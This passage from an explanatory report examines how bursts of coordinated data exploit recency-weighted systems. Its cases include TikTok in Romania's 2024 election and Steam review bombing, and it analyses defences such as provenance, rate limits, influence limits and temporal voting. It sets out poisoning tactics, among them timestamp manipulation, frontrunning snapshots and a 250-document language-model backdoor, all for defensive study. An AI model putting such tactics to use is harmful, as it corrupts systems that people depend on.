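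TikTok later disclosed a much larger network. VSquare, an investigative news site, reports that it had 27,217 accounts, was run through a seller of fake engagement, and was removed in December 2024. According to VIGINUM, the accounts mostly posted comments, and they promoted the party AUR and, "to a lesser extent", Georgescu. This may not be the network of 25,000 accounts that the intelligence service reported, although the sizes are similar, and TikTok's figures don't show how much of the activity came before the vote.

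The timing fits a burst. The followers and views of Georgescu's own account tripled between November 10 and 24, and one hashtag with his name gained 73.2 million views in a week. But interest in any successful candidate rises just before an election. According to the Romanian notes, TikTok agreed that the accounts promoting Georgescu had not grown organically, though it attributed the activity to "coordinated volunteers". If volunteers were responsible, part of the campaign resembled the Indian one more than the Turkish one.

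There is good evidence that influencers were paid, but much less about who was ultimately behind the payments. More than 100 influencers, with over 8 million followers in total, were recruited through a marketing platform to describe an ideal candidate without naming anyone. Coordinated accounts then named Georgescu in the comments. Some influencers confirmed being paid between a few tens and a few hundred euros. Romania's interior ministry said the campaign's videos and hashtags reached ninth place in TikTok's worldwide trends.

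Separately, one Romanian user gave influencers who supported Georgescu at least $381,000 in TikTok gifts in the month before the vote. According to ChainCatcher, the donor says the gifts were ordinary tips from a fan with money to spare.

The Romanian authorities suggested a foreign state was involved. The House committee's report, a partisan document that attacks European regulation of online speech, cites press reports that another Romanian party paid for the campaign. Both accounts could be partly right, since the influencers, gifts and comment network may have had different backers.

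The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over manipulation of the platform's recommender and its handling of political advertising (SCL, *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The Commission was still collecting facts in January 2026 (Romania Insider, *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections*, 2026). That October, it was still asking TikTok for evidence and could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). The preliminary finding it announced in November 2026 concerned harm to users' mental health, not elections (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

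Suspicious accounts also appeared before the repeat election in May 2025. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* counted 323 accounts that impersonated candidates or parties over five weeks.

This evidence doesn't show how many extra people saw Georgescu's videos because of the coordinated activity, or whether the feed's response depended on favouring recent data. VIGINUM also cautions that greater online visibility can't by itself explain a vote.

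### Review bombing on Steam

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has a much simpler system. Buyers mark a game as recommended or not, and the shop summarises the share of positive reviews in a phrase such as "Very Positive" or "Mixed". It shows one score for all reviews and another for those from the past 30 days. The recent score is calculated over a sliding window with a fixed formula, and no model learns from it.

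In September 2017 a co-founder of the studio behind the game *Firewatch* threatened to have a popular YouTuber's video of it taken down, after the YouTuber used a racial slur in another broadcast. Angry players posted negative reviews. TechPowerUp reported that the game's recent score fell to "Mixed" while its historical score was "Very Positive".

Steam counts recent reviews towards both its overall score and its recent score, so comparing the two shows unusually clearly what recency weighting does. Suppose a game has 20,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, including 300 from the past month that are also 90% positive. If 200 people then post negative reviews in two days, the overall score falls to 89%, but the recent score falls to 54%. A month later, those negative reviews no longer count towards the recent score, which returns to 90% if other buyers still feel as they did before.

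Valve, which runs Steam, first responded by adding charts of positive and negative reviews over time, so that shoppers could see a burst. According to Neowin's *Histograms added to Steam's user review system to combat review bombing*, Valve argued that scores usually recover when the anger is about something outside the game. PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts* quotes the developer Megan Fox, who objected that older games get too few new reviews for their scores to recover.

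The arithmetic supports Fox on the overall score. For a small game with 500 reviews, the same burst would lower that score from 90% to 64%. At ten new reviews a month, the score would take about 24 years to return to 85%. The game's recent score would recover in a month, so here the shorter window limits the damage.

### Discarding the burst

In 2019 Valve went further and began to exclude off-topic review bombs from a game's score, according to GameRevolution, which reports that Valve defined a review bomb as a large number of reviews posted in a short time to lower the score. PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* explains that the excluded reviews stay visible, the shop page carries a notice, and users can choose to have those reviews counted.

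The exclusion covers every review posted in the affected period, including those by people who had nothing to do with the campaign, as TechSpot points out. In the example, excluding a two-day burst would remove about 20 ordinary reviews. Excluding a two-week campaign would remove about 140, nearly half a month's worth, and the score would not reflect any real change in the game during that time.

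Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020) reports that Valve acted on 44 review bombs in the first year. That count doesn't measure how many bursts Valve missed, how far the bursts moved scores, or how many sincere complaints Valve discarded.

The main difficulty is that many review bombs are sincere protests about the product. Palumbo, in *Steam Just Added Histograms To Help Customers Make Sense of Review Bombing*, lists disappointing updates, sudden price rises and new in-game purchases among the causes. If an update breaks a game and draws hundreds of negative reviews in two days, a recent score should reflect them. This is concept drift, and it looks the same as an attack from timing alone.

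Valve therefore judges bursts by their subject, which is also open to dispute. It counts complaints about copy protection and changes to licence terms as off-topic, arguing that most players don't care about them, though a buyer whose copy-protected game won't run without an internet connection might disagree. Before adding the charts in 2017, Valve considered temporarily locking reviews during a surge, but decided against it because it didn't want to stop players discussing what had upset them. PC Gamer observed that even an automatic lock would amount to declaring the campaign illegitimate.

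### Did recency cause the effect?

One way to compare the campaigns is to ask what the same activity would have achieved under a ranking with a long memory:

| Campaign | Length of the burst | What it bought | How long that lasted | Effect with a long memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish fake trends | Minutes | A high place on the trending list | Median of 105 minutes | Almost none |
| Indian hashtag campaigns | An agreed time on one day | A place on the national list, in 62 of 75 cases | Not reported | Probably much smaller |
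| TikTok in Romania | About two weeks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Steam review bombs | Often days | A much lower recent score | About a month after the last review | Smaller, but longer-lasting |

The Turkish case is the clearest example of recency weighting causing the effect, and also the hardest to fix by changing the weighting. Twitter could have checked for deletions or suspicious accounts, but it couldn't have given last month's tweets equal weight, because a trending list is meant to show what has just become popular. Steam can show a long-term score beside a recent one because both are useful to shoppers.

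Recency weighting increased the effect of review bursts on Steam scores, but it was not the only cause. A burst seriously damages both the recent and overall scores of a game with few reviews, just as it does the score of an obscure item in a recommender.

TikTok is the only one of these services where the campaign could plausibly have altered what a trained model had learned, but it also has the least evidence about the ranking. To test for an effect, someone with access to TikTok's records would have to rerun the recommender for those two weeks without the coordinated activity, compare how often it showed Georgescu's videos, and then repeat the test with slower updates. A count of suspicious accounts can't show whether the ranking changed. The Commission can demand the data, but it has not published such a test.

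## Checking where data comes from and limiting how fast it counts

The platforms had already let in the users behind Turkey's fake trends and the comment network in Romania. Before data from such accounts reaches a model, an operator can check where each record came from and cap how much any source can add in a given period. Neither measure requires the operator to judge whether a record is true.

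### What a provenance check can establish

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from, who supplied it and when. For a product rating, it might consist of the account that posted it, the matching purchase and the time it reached the server. Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures are two standard tools for detecting later changes to the data. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. A signature is a code that a device or person creates with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the data came from the holder of the secret key and hasn't changed since.

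The provenance record has to stay with the data for as long as the operator uses that data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* points out that a language model goes through several training stages after pretraining, each drawing on different and potentially untrusted sources. A developer who merges those sources without recording where each example came from can't later remove one supplier's examples and retrain.

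A valid signature on a one-star rating shows which account posted it, but the account holder may still be lying. Steam accepts reviews only from people who have the game, but review bombs still happen there. Accounts also change hands, and a provenance check on the hijacked accounts in the Turkish campaign would have pointed to real people with long histories.

### Why the server should set the date

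When newer data counts for more, an attacker who can set a record's date can also control its weight. On the invented ratings site with the seven-day half-life, the honest ratings have a combined weight of about 1,061. Suppose the site trusted whatever date came with each rating. A rating dated 28 days in the future would be four half-lives newer than one posted today, so it would count 16 times as much. The 300 one-star ratings would then have a weight of 4,800, or 82% of the total, and the average would fall to about 1.6 instead of 3.7.

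Rejecting future dates would stop this, but the attacker could still backdate the ratings to hide the burst. Spread over the past four weeks, they would look like about 11 extra ratings a day. But older ratings count for less, so the fakes would hold about 9% of the weight instead of 22%.

The defence in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* assumes that attackers can't set dates directly. The paper suggests that an operator who collects data continuously can date each record by when it was first seen. Attackers can still choose when to post. They might also make clean data look newer than it is by blocking someone's original upload and submitting it again later.

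Arrival times can mislead even when there is no attacker. A phone that has been offline for a month may upload four-week-old readings, and a server that dates them by arrival will treat them as fresh. One solution is to keep both the reported recording date and the arrival date, weight each record by the older of the two, and use arrival times to look for bursts. An attacker then gains nothing by putting future dates on records, and backdated records still show up as a burst.

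### Judging a source by its effect on the model

Until 2017, people mainly used provenance records to investigate attacks after they happened. That year, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues used them in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* to filter the data before training, which they believed nobody had done before. They assume that an attacker usually controls some sources but not all. If one sensor is compromised, much of its data is probably bad, so it makes sense to judge its records together.

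One method divides the untrusted data by source, such as a device, an account or a firmware version. For each source, it trains one model with that source's data and one without, and tests both on a small set of trusted examples. If the model trained without the source does better, the method discards all of that source's data.

An earlier method called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) applies the same test to individual records. One bad record among a thousand hardly changes a model, so its effect is easier to miss than the combined effect of a hundred. Grouping records by device also saves computation, because an operator with 1,000 records from ten devices makes ten comparisons instead of 1,000.

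Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on simulated devices. Compromised devices sent only poison and honest ones sent only clean data. In one set of runs, each device supplied 50 records for a two-class problem, and the classifier's accuracy was:

| Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Provenance defence | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
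| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The defence helped a great deal when the attack was severe, but with only a tenth of the devices compromised it did worse than no defence. When it wrongly flags an honest device, it discards everything that device sent, which can do more harm than mild poisoning. The results were also inconsistent. Accuracy was higher with half the devices compromised than with 30%, and in other runs, with 100 records per device, the defence stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

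The method also depends on having enough trusted examples. In a test with 1,000 training records, 200 of them poisoned, it needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and about 280 to remove nearly all the poison.

For operators with no trusted data, Baracaldo and colleagues split each source's records between training and testing, and remove the suspect source from both halves when they evaluate it. A small simulation with 200 legitimate records and 30 false ones from a compromised source shows why. Removing the false records from the training data alone moved the classifier's boundary almost to the right place, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the false records in the test half now counted as errors. When the source was removed from the test half too, measured accuracy rose to 93%. Baracaldo and colleagues left a fuller evaluation of this version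 for later.

They also left open what happens when several sources collude. If two accounts send the same poison, removing the data from either one may change little because the other's data remains. An attacker who can open accounts freely could send one record from each, leaving no groups to test.

The experiments used a single batch of data, so they don't cover a model that follows concept drift, where the filter's design suggests a problem. If the trusted examples are a few months old, training on data from the first source to report a real change will make the model worse on those examples, and the filter will discard that data. An operator who wants fast adaptation would have to keep refreshing the trusted set, which takes time and money.

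### What the official guidance recommends

NIST's 2025 taxonomy recommends access controls on training data, filtering, and ways to attest to the data's origin and integrity. In May 2025, CISA and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on AI data security. It advises operators to track where data came from, verify it with hashes, sign approved revisions, and log every change in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

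OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Its entry on poisoning, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, recommends tracking where data comes from, vetting suppliers, keeping versions of datasets and watching for anomalies during training. It also suggests storing what users submit in a searchable database instead of training on it, so that the operator can correct it without retraining the model. This keeps poisoned submissions out of the weights, but the model may still retrieve a planted falsehood from the database.

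The same entry describes two attacks that exploit timing. In split-view poisoning, someone changes a web page after a dataset's curators have listed it but before a developer downloads it. A hash taken at the time of listing would reveal the change. In frontrunning poisoning, someone edits a site such as Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, leaving moderators no time to undo the edit. A hash wouldn't detect this, because the snapshot itself contains the poisoned page. The operator would have to make the snapshot time unpredictable or accept only edits that have survived for a while.

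OWASP (2026) replaced that list in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that poisoning moved from fourth place to fifth in a ranking based three-quarters on a community vote and one-quarter on recorded incidents. The move is therefore weak evidence of how often poisoning happens. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* says the new entry covers any point where a continuous-learning pipeline takes in content without validation. It adds that an operator can't patch a poisoned model and has to recheck the data, retrain or replace the model.

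None of the ten measures in OWASP's 2025 entry caps how much one source can contribute in a given period. The advice suits developers who buy or download datasets better than those who train on the public's clicks and votes, because most of the poison in clicks and votes will arrive unaltered and correctly labelled with its source.

### Rate limits and the price of an account

A rate limit caps how much one source, or all sources together, can contribute in a given period. The simplest kind applies to each account. If every account can submit at most c records and an attacker needs m, then:

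accounts needed = m/c

cost of the attack = (m/c) × price of an account

A site that accepts one rating per account forces the attacker in the ratings example to use 300 accounts. If an account costs 10 cents, the attack costs $30. If the site accepts ratings only from people who have bought the product for $20, the attack costs $6,000, though a seller manipulating its own rating would get much of that back. The cap is the same in both cases, so the protection it gives depends mainly on how much each account costs the attacker.

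Van Roy and Yan note that a vendor can open many accounts to rate its own product up and its competitors' products down. Reusing these Sybil accounts lowers the cost of each attack. An account that costs a dollar and survives 20 attacks costs five cents per attack. On Twitter, accounts that had joined many attacks were no more likely to disappear than those that had joined one, so removing accounts after an attack matters as much as making them expensive to create.

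Caps also change the best timing for the attacker, because a sudden burst then takes many more accounts than a slow attack. Suppose a site counts clicks with a seven-day half-life and each account can click once a day. To reach a weight of 300 in a single day, an attacker needs 300 accounts. But one account that clicks every day builds up a weight of up to 10.6, because its older clicks still partly count, so about 30 accounts clicking daily would reach the same weight in a month.

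Forgetting helps the defender here because the half-life limits each account's total weight to 10.6 times its daily allowance. If clicks kept their full weight forever, an account's weight would grow every day, though the honest total would grow too.

A second limit applies to groups of linked accounts, which may share a payment card, device or network address, or act together too often for it to be chance. If the operator sorts the 300 accounts into ten groups and accepts five ratings from each group, only 50 fake ratings get through. The attacker can respond by buying accounts with nothing in common, which presumably cost more. The limit can also exclude honest ratings from people who share something, such as students on one campus network.

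The third kind caps the influence of all new data in a period, whoever sent it. On an ordinary day, the ratings site's 100 new ratings hold 9.4% of the weight. On the day of the attack, three-quarters of the 400 new ratings are fake. If the site capped each day's ratings at 15% of the weight, the fakes would hold 11% instead of 22%, and the average would fall to 4.1 instead of 3.7. Even a million fakes couldn't push the average below about 4.0 that day.

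The site can apply this cap without knowing who is behind the accounts, but the cap only delays an attack. An attacker who floods the site every day takes 15% of the remaining honest weight each day and holds more than half of the total by the fifth day. If the site enforced the cap by accepting the first 200 ratings of the day and rejecting the rest, an attacker could fill the quota just after midnight and block everyone else's ratings. Reducing the weight of every rating from that day avoids this, though honest ratings lose weight along with the fakes.

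### A ceiling on how far the attacker can push

For the anomaly detector with a fixed memory, an attacker who supplies all the traffic can move the centre as far as they like. Kloft and Laskov asked what happens when the attacker supplies only a share ν of it. Every attack point still moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, where n is the size of the memory. Honest points now arrive in between. On average they lie at the original centre, so when the centre has moved by D radii, each one pulls it back by D/n. The expected change from one arriving point is therefore:

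expected change in D = [ν − (1 − ν) × D]/n

The pull grows as the centre moves, until it balances the push. Setting the change to zero gives the ceiling:

D ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

The average distance an attacker can move the centre, measured in radii, is at most the number of attack points per honest point, however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the traffic, an attacker can move it by about 0.05 radii. Moving it one radius takes half of the traffic, and moving it five radii takes five-sixths.

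The size of the memory doesn't appear in the ceiling. It affects only how quickly the centre approaches it:

expected D after i arrivals = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] × ν/(1 − ν)

For n = 1,000 and an attacker with 10% of the traffic, the centre moves 90% of the maximum distance after about 2,560 arrivals. By the same reasoning, a detector that starts with 1,000 points and never forgets has the same maximum, but its centre takes about 11,900 arrivals to move 90% of the way. When the attacker's share is firmly capped, recency weighting therefore makes the attack faster but doesn't let it go further. The defender is much better off than without a cap, where forgetting reduced the attacker's required effort from exponential to linear.

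The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each arriving point comes from the attacker with the same probability ν, independently of the others.
- Honest traffic stays centred on the same place, so there is no concept drift.
- The detector keeps accepting honest points even after its centre has moved.
- The bound applies to the average outcome. A single run can exceed it, though the variation shrinks as the memory grows.

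The first assumption fails when an attacker sends requests in a burst. Suppose a site gets 10,000 honest requests a day and limits the attacker to 5% of the daily total, or 526 requests. These requests can move a detector with a memory of 1,000 by about 0.05 radii if they are spread evenly, but by 0.53 radii, ten times the ceiling, if they are sent one after another. The detector's memory covers only about two and a half hours of traffic, so a daily cap applies over far too long a period to protect it. Operators have to enforce the cap over shorter periods for models with shorter memories.

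Kloft and Laskov dropped the third assumption in a second result. As the ball moves, it leaves some honest points outside, and the detector stops learning from them, which strengthens the attacker's push. The operator therefore tracks the false-positive rate, the share of normal requests that the detector flags. If it rises above a limit α, the operator restores a safe version and pauses learning. The ceiling becomes:

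D ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)]/[(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With 5% of the traffic and a 0.5% limit on false positives, this comes to 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The proof also requires honest traffic to be spread symmetrically around the centre.

They checked these limits on the 2,950 web requests from Fraunhofer FIRST. For each of 20 classes of exploit, they measured how far it lay outside the ball and used the first formula to calculate the share of traffic an attacker would need. The distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 radii, and the shares from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated the full attack for one exploit with a calculated threshold of 15.2%. It failed when the attacker had 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The formula was therefore accurate for that exploit, but they did not test the other 19 thresholds by simulation.

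Sending 15% of the traffic on a busy site might be too expensive for most criminals, as Kloft and Laskov argue, but on a quiet site it might take only a few dozen requests. The operator can't cap the attacker's share directly, because nobody labels the attacker's requests, but a per-account limit caps it indirectly. If the attacker has A accounts, each capped at c requests a day, and honest users send R requests a day, the ceiling is Ac/R. With a cap of 20, reaching 0.18 radii takes at least 90 accounts if there are 10,000 honest requests a day, and at least nine if there are 1,000.

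Kloft and Laskov didn't consider a traffic limit enough by itself and preferred to combine it with the false-positive check. To measure the false-positive rate reliably, they suggested holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it. That delay would give the operator a day to notice a burst, but the detector would always be a day out of date.

### Influence that a rater has to earn

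The caps described so far treat new and ten-year-old accounts alike. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes the Influence Limiter, an algorithm Resnick and Sami first published in 2007 that gives raters more influence as they prove useful. It processes ratings in order and records how much each one changed the prediction for a particular user. When that user later rates the item, the algorithm checks whether the earlier rating made the prediction better or worse, and credits or debits the rater accordingly.

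The algorithm then limits the rater's influence on the next item:

largest possible harm ≤ net benefit so far + c/n

The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and c, the total harm it can tolerate. No account can do more than c/n of harm beyond the good it has done, so n fake accounts can do at most c of net harm in total. The proof needs only mild technical assumptions about the attack and doesn't require a majority of honest raters.

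Suppose the operator sets c at 10 units of prediction error and n at 1,000. A new rater can then do up to 0.01 units of harm, and a rater whose ratings have removed 0.5 units of error can do up to 0.51. A rater gains no influence by copying the crowd, because a rating that agrees with the current prediction doesn't change it. To gain influence, an attacker has to improve the predictions with information the system lacked, and the bound subtracts that improvement from the later harm.

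However, the bound applies to total damage, and Resnick and Sami say explicitly that they don't try to prevent damage to any single item. An attacker could spend months giving useful ratings to obscure products, then use all the credit on one item during a holiday sale. The earlier ratings would offset the damage in the total, but not for whoever was harmed by the attack. Stolen accounts are also more valuable under this scheme because they come with credit that someone else earned.

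The algorithm counts only the immediate effect of a rating. A fake rating can also distort later predictions, or put an item in front of real users whose clicks then keep it there, as in the feedback loop described for recommenders. Resnick and Sami acknowledge the first gap and suggest addressing it in further work.

Protection against more fake accounts means ignoring more of what honest newcomers report. The information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(n/c), which grows slowly. With c at 10, preparing for a million fake accounts instead of a thousand multiplies the bound by 2.5. But Resnick and Sami proved that any system with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, lose information at this rate, because it can't distinguish an informed rater from a lucky guesser until it has seen many ratings. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a robust system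 has to ignore everyone, so no scoring rule removes the need to make accounts difficult or expensive to open.

### What the limits cost honest users

Limits on how fast data counts affect newcomers first. Under the Influence Limiter, even a knowledgeable new user has almost no influence until several of their ratings have been confirmed. This delay matters most where recency weighting is most useful, such as when a new kind of scam or product appears, because the first people to report it may well be new to the system.

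Limits on all new data also reduce the effect of real surges. If a faulty update breaks a product and 300 real buyers complain in one day, the 15% cap limits the drop in the average just as it would for 300 fake complaints. The problem is worse for breaking news, where interest may last only a few hours and a delayed response is useless. Still, the cap is less drastic than Valve's practice of excluding every review from the affected period. It also doesn't slow the response to ordinary drift. If new buyers start giving 2.5 stars at the usual rate of 100 ratings a day, the cap never applies. An operator can set it just above normal daily variation, so that it slows the average's response only when volume jumps.

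Identity checks reduce privacy. Making accounts harder to create usually means asking for a phone number, a payment card or an official document, and linking accounts means storing information about devices and networks. Some honest people will stay away, especially those who have reason to fear being identified, and their absence also biases the data. Requiring a purchase is less intrusive, because the shop already has a record of it, but this works only where there is something to buy.

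A patient attacker can stay under all of these caps, which matters more if the attack needs only a certain number of examples than if it needs a large share of the data. Against an average or the anomaly detector, a small share has a small effect, and the attacker has to keep supplying poisoned data to maintain it. Language models may not have that protection. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. Under a limit of ten documents per account per month, 25 accounts could supply that many in one month, or five accounts in five months. In that study, all the poisoned documents were included in a single training run, so nobody knows whether the attack would still work if they were spread over months of separate updates.

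## Learning rules and release checks that blunt a burst

Provenance checks and caps control which data gets in and how much it counts. An operator can also change how the model learns to limit the influence of whatever gets through in a short period, and can test each new version before releasing it.

### One vote for each period

In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi propose a learning rule called temporal aggregation. The operator divides time into periods, such as months, and at the end of each period trains a separate model on the last n periods of data, where n can be as low as one. The latest k models then vote on how to classify each new input, and the answer with the most votes is used.

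When n is one, each month of data controls exactly one vote, however many examples it contains. A burst can therefore take over only one model, even if it is large enough to take almost all the weight in an average. Votes also have to pass a threshold to change the result, so an attacker with a third of them changes nothing if the other models agree. A third of the weight in an average would move it a third of the way toward the attacker's value.

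The two limits in the guarantees are measures of time, not of the number of poisoned examples:

earliness = last month of data collection − month of the first poisoned example + 1

duration = month of the last poisoned example − month of the first + 1

If data collection ends in December and the poison arrives in September and October, the attack has an earliness of four months and a duration of two. Within those months, the attacker can add any number of examples and remove clean ones.

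An attack with an earliness of τ months can affect only the last τ models. In the worst case they all switch to the same wrong answer. The current answer is therefore safe against any such attack if:

older models' votes for it ≥ older models' votes for any rival + τ

The answer needs one more vote if the tie-breaking rule favours the rival. Each month of data goes into n models, so an attack lasting τ months can affect up to τ + n − 1 models. The answer is safe from such an attack if it would still win whichever run of τ + n − 1 consecutive models the attacker took over.

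Suppose 12 monthly models vote and all give the same answer. An attacker who controls five of them loses seven to five, while one who controls six forces a tie. If each model uses one month of data, the answer is safe from any attack that began within the last five months, and from any older attack that lasted no more than five months. If each model uses three months of data, a three-month attack can reach five models, so the answer is safe from older attacks only if they lasted no more than three months. The earliness limit stays at five months, because poison that arrived in the last five months can't affect models trained before then.

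The same vote also delays real changes. If the correct answer changes and every new model learns it immediately, the majority switches only in the seventh month. With 24 models, it would switch in the thirteenth.

A slow attack over seven months can also succeed, but it may take the attacker more effort. If each monthly model required the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, an attacker would need 1,750, spread over seven months in the right amounts. This is an inference from the two results, and nobody appears to have tested it.

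The guarantees also require each model to depend only on its own months of data. If an operator saves time by starting each month's training from the previous month's weights, one poisoned month can affect every later model. This requirement makes the rule hard to apply to large models, which are too expensive to train from scratch every month.

### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the rule on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published from February 2012 to December 2017 (71 months). The task was to predict which of 41 sections a headline came from. A fixed, pretrained language model converted each headline into 768 numbers, and each month's model was a small linear classifier trained on those numbers. For each of the last 35 months, the classifiers learned only from earlier months.

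Before combining any models, the researchers measured how accurate a single classifier was with different amounts of history:

| Section | Latest month only | Latest 3 months | Latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All headlines | 54.1% | 53.8% | 53.2% |
| World news | 59.0% | 46.6% | 25.6% |
| Politics | 62.1% | 57.5% | 54.0% |
| Travel | 52.3% | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| College | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.3% |

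Older data hardly changed overall accuracy, but it cut accuracy on world news by more than half and raised it on travel and college. An operator who picked one memory length for the whole site would lose a lot of accuracy in some sections.

Combining the models reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The main measure of protection was the robust fraction, the share of test headlines that the models classified correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any attack within a given limit. With 24 models, each trained on one month, a sizeable share of headlines were safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Eleven months is the longest guarantee possible with 24 votes. The duration figures are lower because an attack limited only in duration can fall in whichever months supplied the most correct votes.

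The researchers calculated these guarantees from the votes, without running any attacks. An operator can do the same for a live system, even one that may already contain poison, to find out how long an attack would have had to last to change a particular answer. Using more models improved the protection considerably, but training each one on more months of data weakened it against long attacks.

### Filters for a model that learns one example at a time

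Many models update after every example, so they have no monthly versions to vote. Their operators usually rely on a filter that rejects suspicious examples before the model learns from them. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, asked when four common filters work, using the two-class logistic regression described earlier. The attacker knows the filter and its settings:

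| Filter | What it does | When it permits rapid poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Rejects inputs whose feature values are too large overall | Always |
| Trusted labeller | Lets the attacker choose the input but not its label | When small inputs that push the model the attacker's way get through |
| Distance to centre | Rejects examples too far from the average of their class | When the allowed distance is greater than the distance from a class average to zero |
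| Slab | Measures that distance only along the line joining the two class averages | When the accepted band for either class includes zero |

Zero matters because each example moves the weights along the direction of its features, forwards or backwards depending on the label. If a filter accepts inputs whose features are all close to zero, the attacker can find an acceptable one pointing in almost any direction. Each has a small effect, but the effects add up. In these cases the number of poisoned examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants, so halving the remaining distance to the target takes roughly the same number each time. Stricter filter settings can make some targets unreachable, however many poisoned examples the attacker sends.

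In one set of tests, the attacker added a burst of 80 to 200 examples at the end of the data and tried to turn the model into its opposite. Three of the four attacks usually came close when the filter was loose. The fourth, designed for models that train on all their data at once, failed because it ignored the order of the examples. The slab filter was the strongest and sometimes made the target unreachable while still accepting 70% to 80% of the clean data.

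In another set of experiments, Wang and colleagues placed poison at random positions in the stream, making up 10% of it, and counted mistakes on clean examples throughout. The slab filter again had the lowest error rates and the length limit the highest. Most filters did best when they kept 70% or 90% of the data, because stricter filters also rejected examples the model needed to learn. With 20% poison, the slab filter still kept errors low, and the distance filter typically kept the error rate below 20%.

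How much damage gets through also depends on how quickly clean data can repair it. Wang and colleagues proved this with two extreme cases. In both, the only defense is a length limit, and there is one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. When the input is a single number whose sign gives the answer, the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean examples. When the input has 10,000 features and each clean example carries information about only one, a poisoned example can damage 1,000 features at once, and the attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

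The distance and slab filters take their class averages from a clean sample collected in advance, and that sample goes out of date, as do the trusted examples in the provenance defence. If the operator updated the averages with new data, an attacker could try to shift them, as with the anomaly detector's centre.

### Bounds against an attacker who adapts

An attacker who can watch the model may change tactics after every update. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating the most harm such an attacker can do. In its setting, each new example has a fixed probability ε of being poisoned, and the attacker chooses the poisoned example's content after seeing everything the model has done so far.

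The method gives every possible state of the model, θ, a score V(θ). For any choice of scores:

long-run average harm ≤ largest possible value of [harm(θ) + expected V(next θ) − V(θ)]

The score after one update is the score before the next, so over a long run the rises and falls in V cancel out and only the average harm remains. If the expression in brackets can't exceed 0.2 whatever the attacker does, neither can the average harm. A computer then searches for the scores that give the lowest bound. Bose and colleagues showed how to do this search efficiently for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.

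An operator can also use the bound to choose settings. The researchers picked the step size and regulariser strength that minimised the ordinary error plus a multiple of the bound on similar tasks. They tested the resulting classifiers on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% poisoned data, and the damage from three kinds of attack always stayed below the bound. They also tested a simple linear model that scores chatbot answers for helpfulness, and badly chosen settings left it much more vulnerable. They leave extending the method to deep networks trained on human feedback for future work.

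With a fixed probability of poisoning, a long run of poisoned observations has almost no chance of happening, so the bound doesn't cover a burst. As with Kloft and Laskov's ceiling, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can do far more damage by sending it all in a row. A limit on average harm over a long run could also allow severe harm in a single afternoon.

### Averaging versions, trimming extremes and waiting

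An operator can soften a burst without changing the training at all by serving an average of several recent versions. Suppose the invented ratings site, with its seven-day half-life, displays the average of its last seven daily scores instead of the latest one. After the burst of 300 one-star ratings, the two approaches give:

| Days after the burst | Latest score | Average of the last seven |
|---|---|---|
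| 0 | 3.73 | 4.39 |
| 3 | 3.89 | 4.11 |
| 6 | 4.03 | 3.89 |
| 13 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| 27 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

Averaging almost removes the damage on the first day and makes the lowest score less extreme. From day five on, however, the averaged score is further from the truth than the unaveraged one, and the two have the same total error over the whole recovery. Averaging therefore helps against an attacker who needs a result on one particular day, but it only delays the effect of a slow attack by a few days.

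The benefit is less certain for a neural network. If each version continues training from the last, later versions inherit any lasting change, and the average soon contains it too. An average also doesn't limit how much one version can contribute, so a single wildly wrong version can spoil it. A vote or a median would prevent this.

Trimming discards the most extreme values before averaging the rest. If the ratings site ignored the lowest and highest 10% of the weight, a slow attack that held 5% of the weight with one-star ratings would disappear. The burst held 22%, so about 12 points out of the remaining 80 would still be fake, or 15% of the weight. Trimming therefore works best against an attacker with a small share. It also removes honest extremes, so if 8% of buyers received a dangerous product and gave it one star, their ratings would vanish. A poisoned example for a backdoor may not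 look extreme, and then trimming wouldn't catch it.

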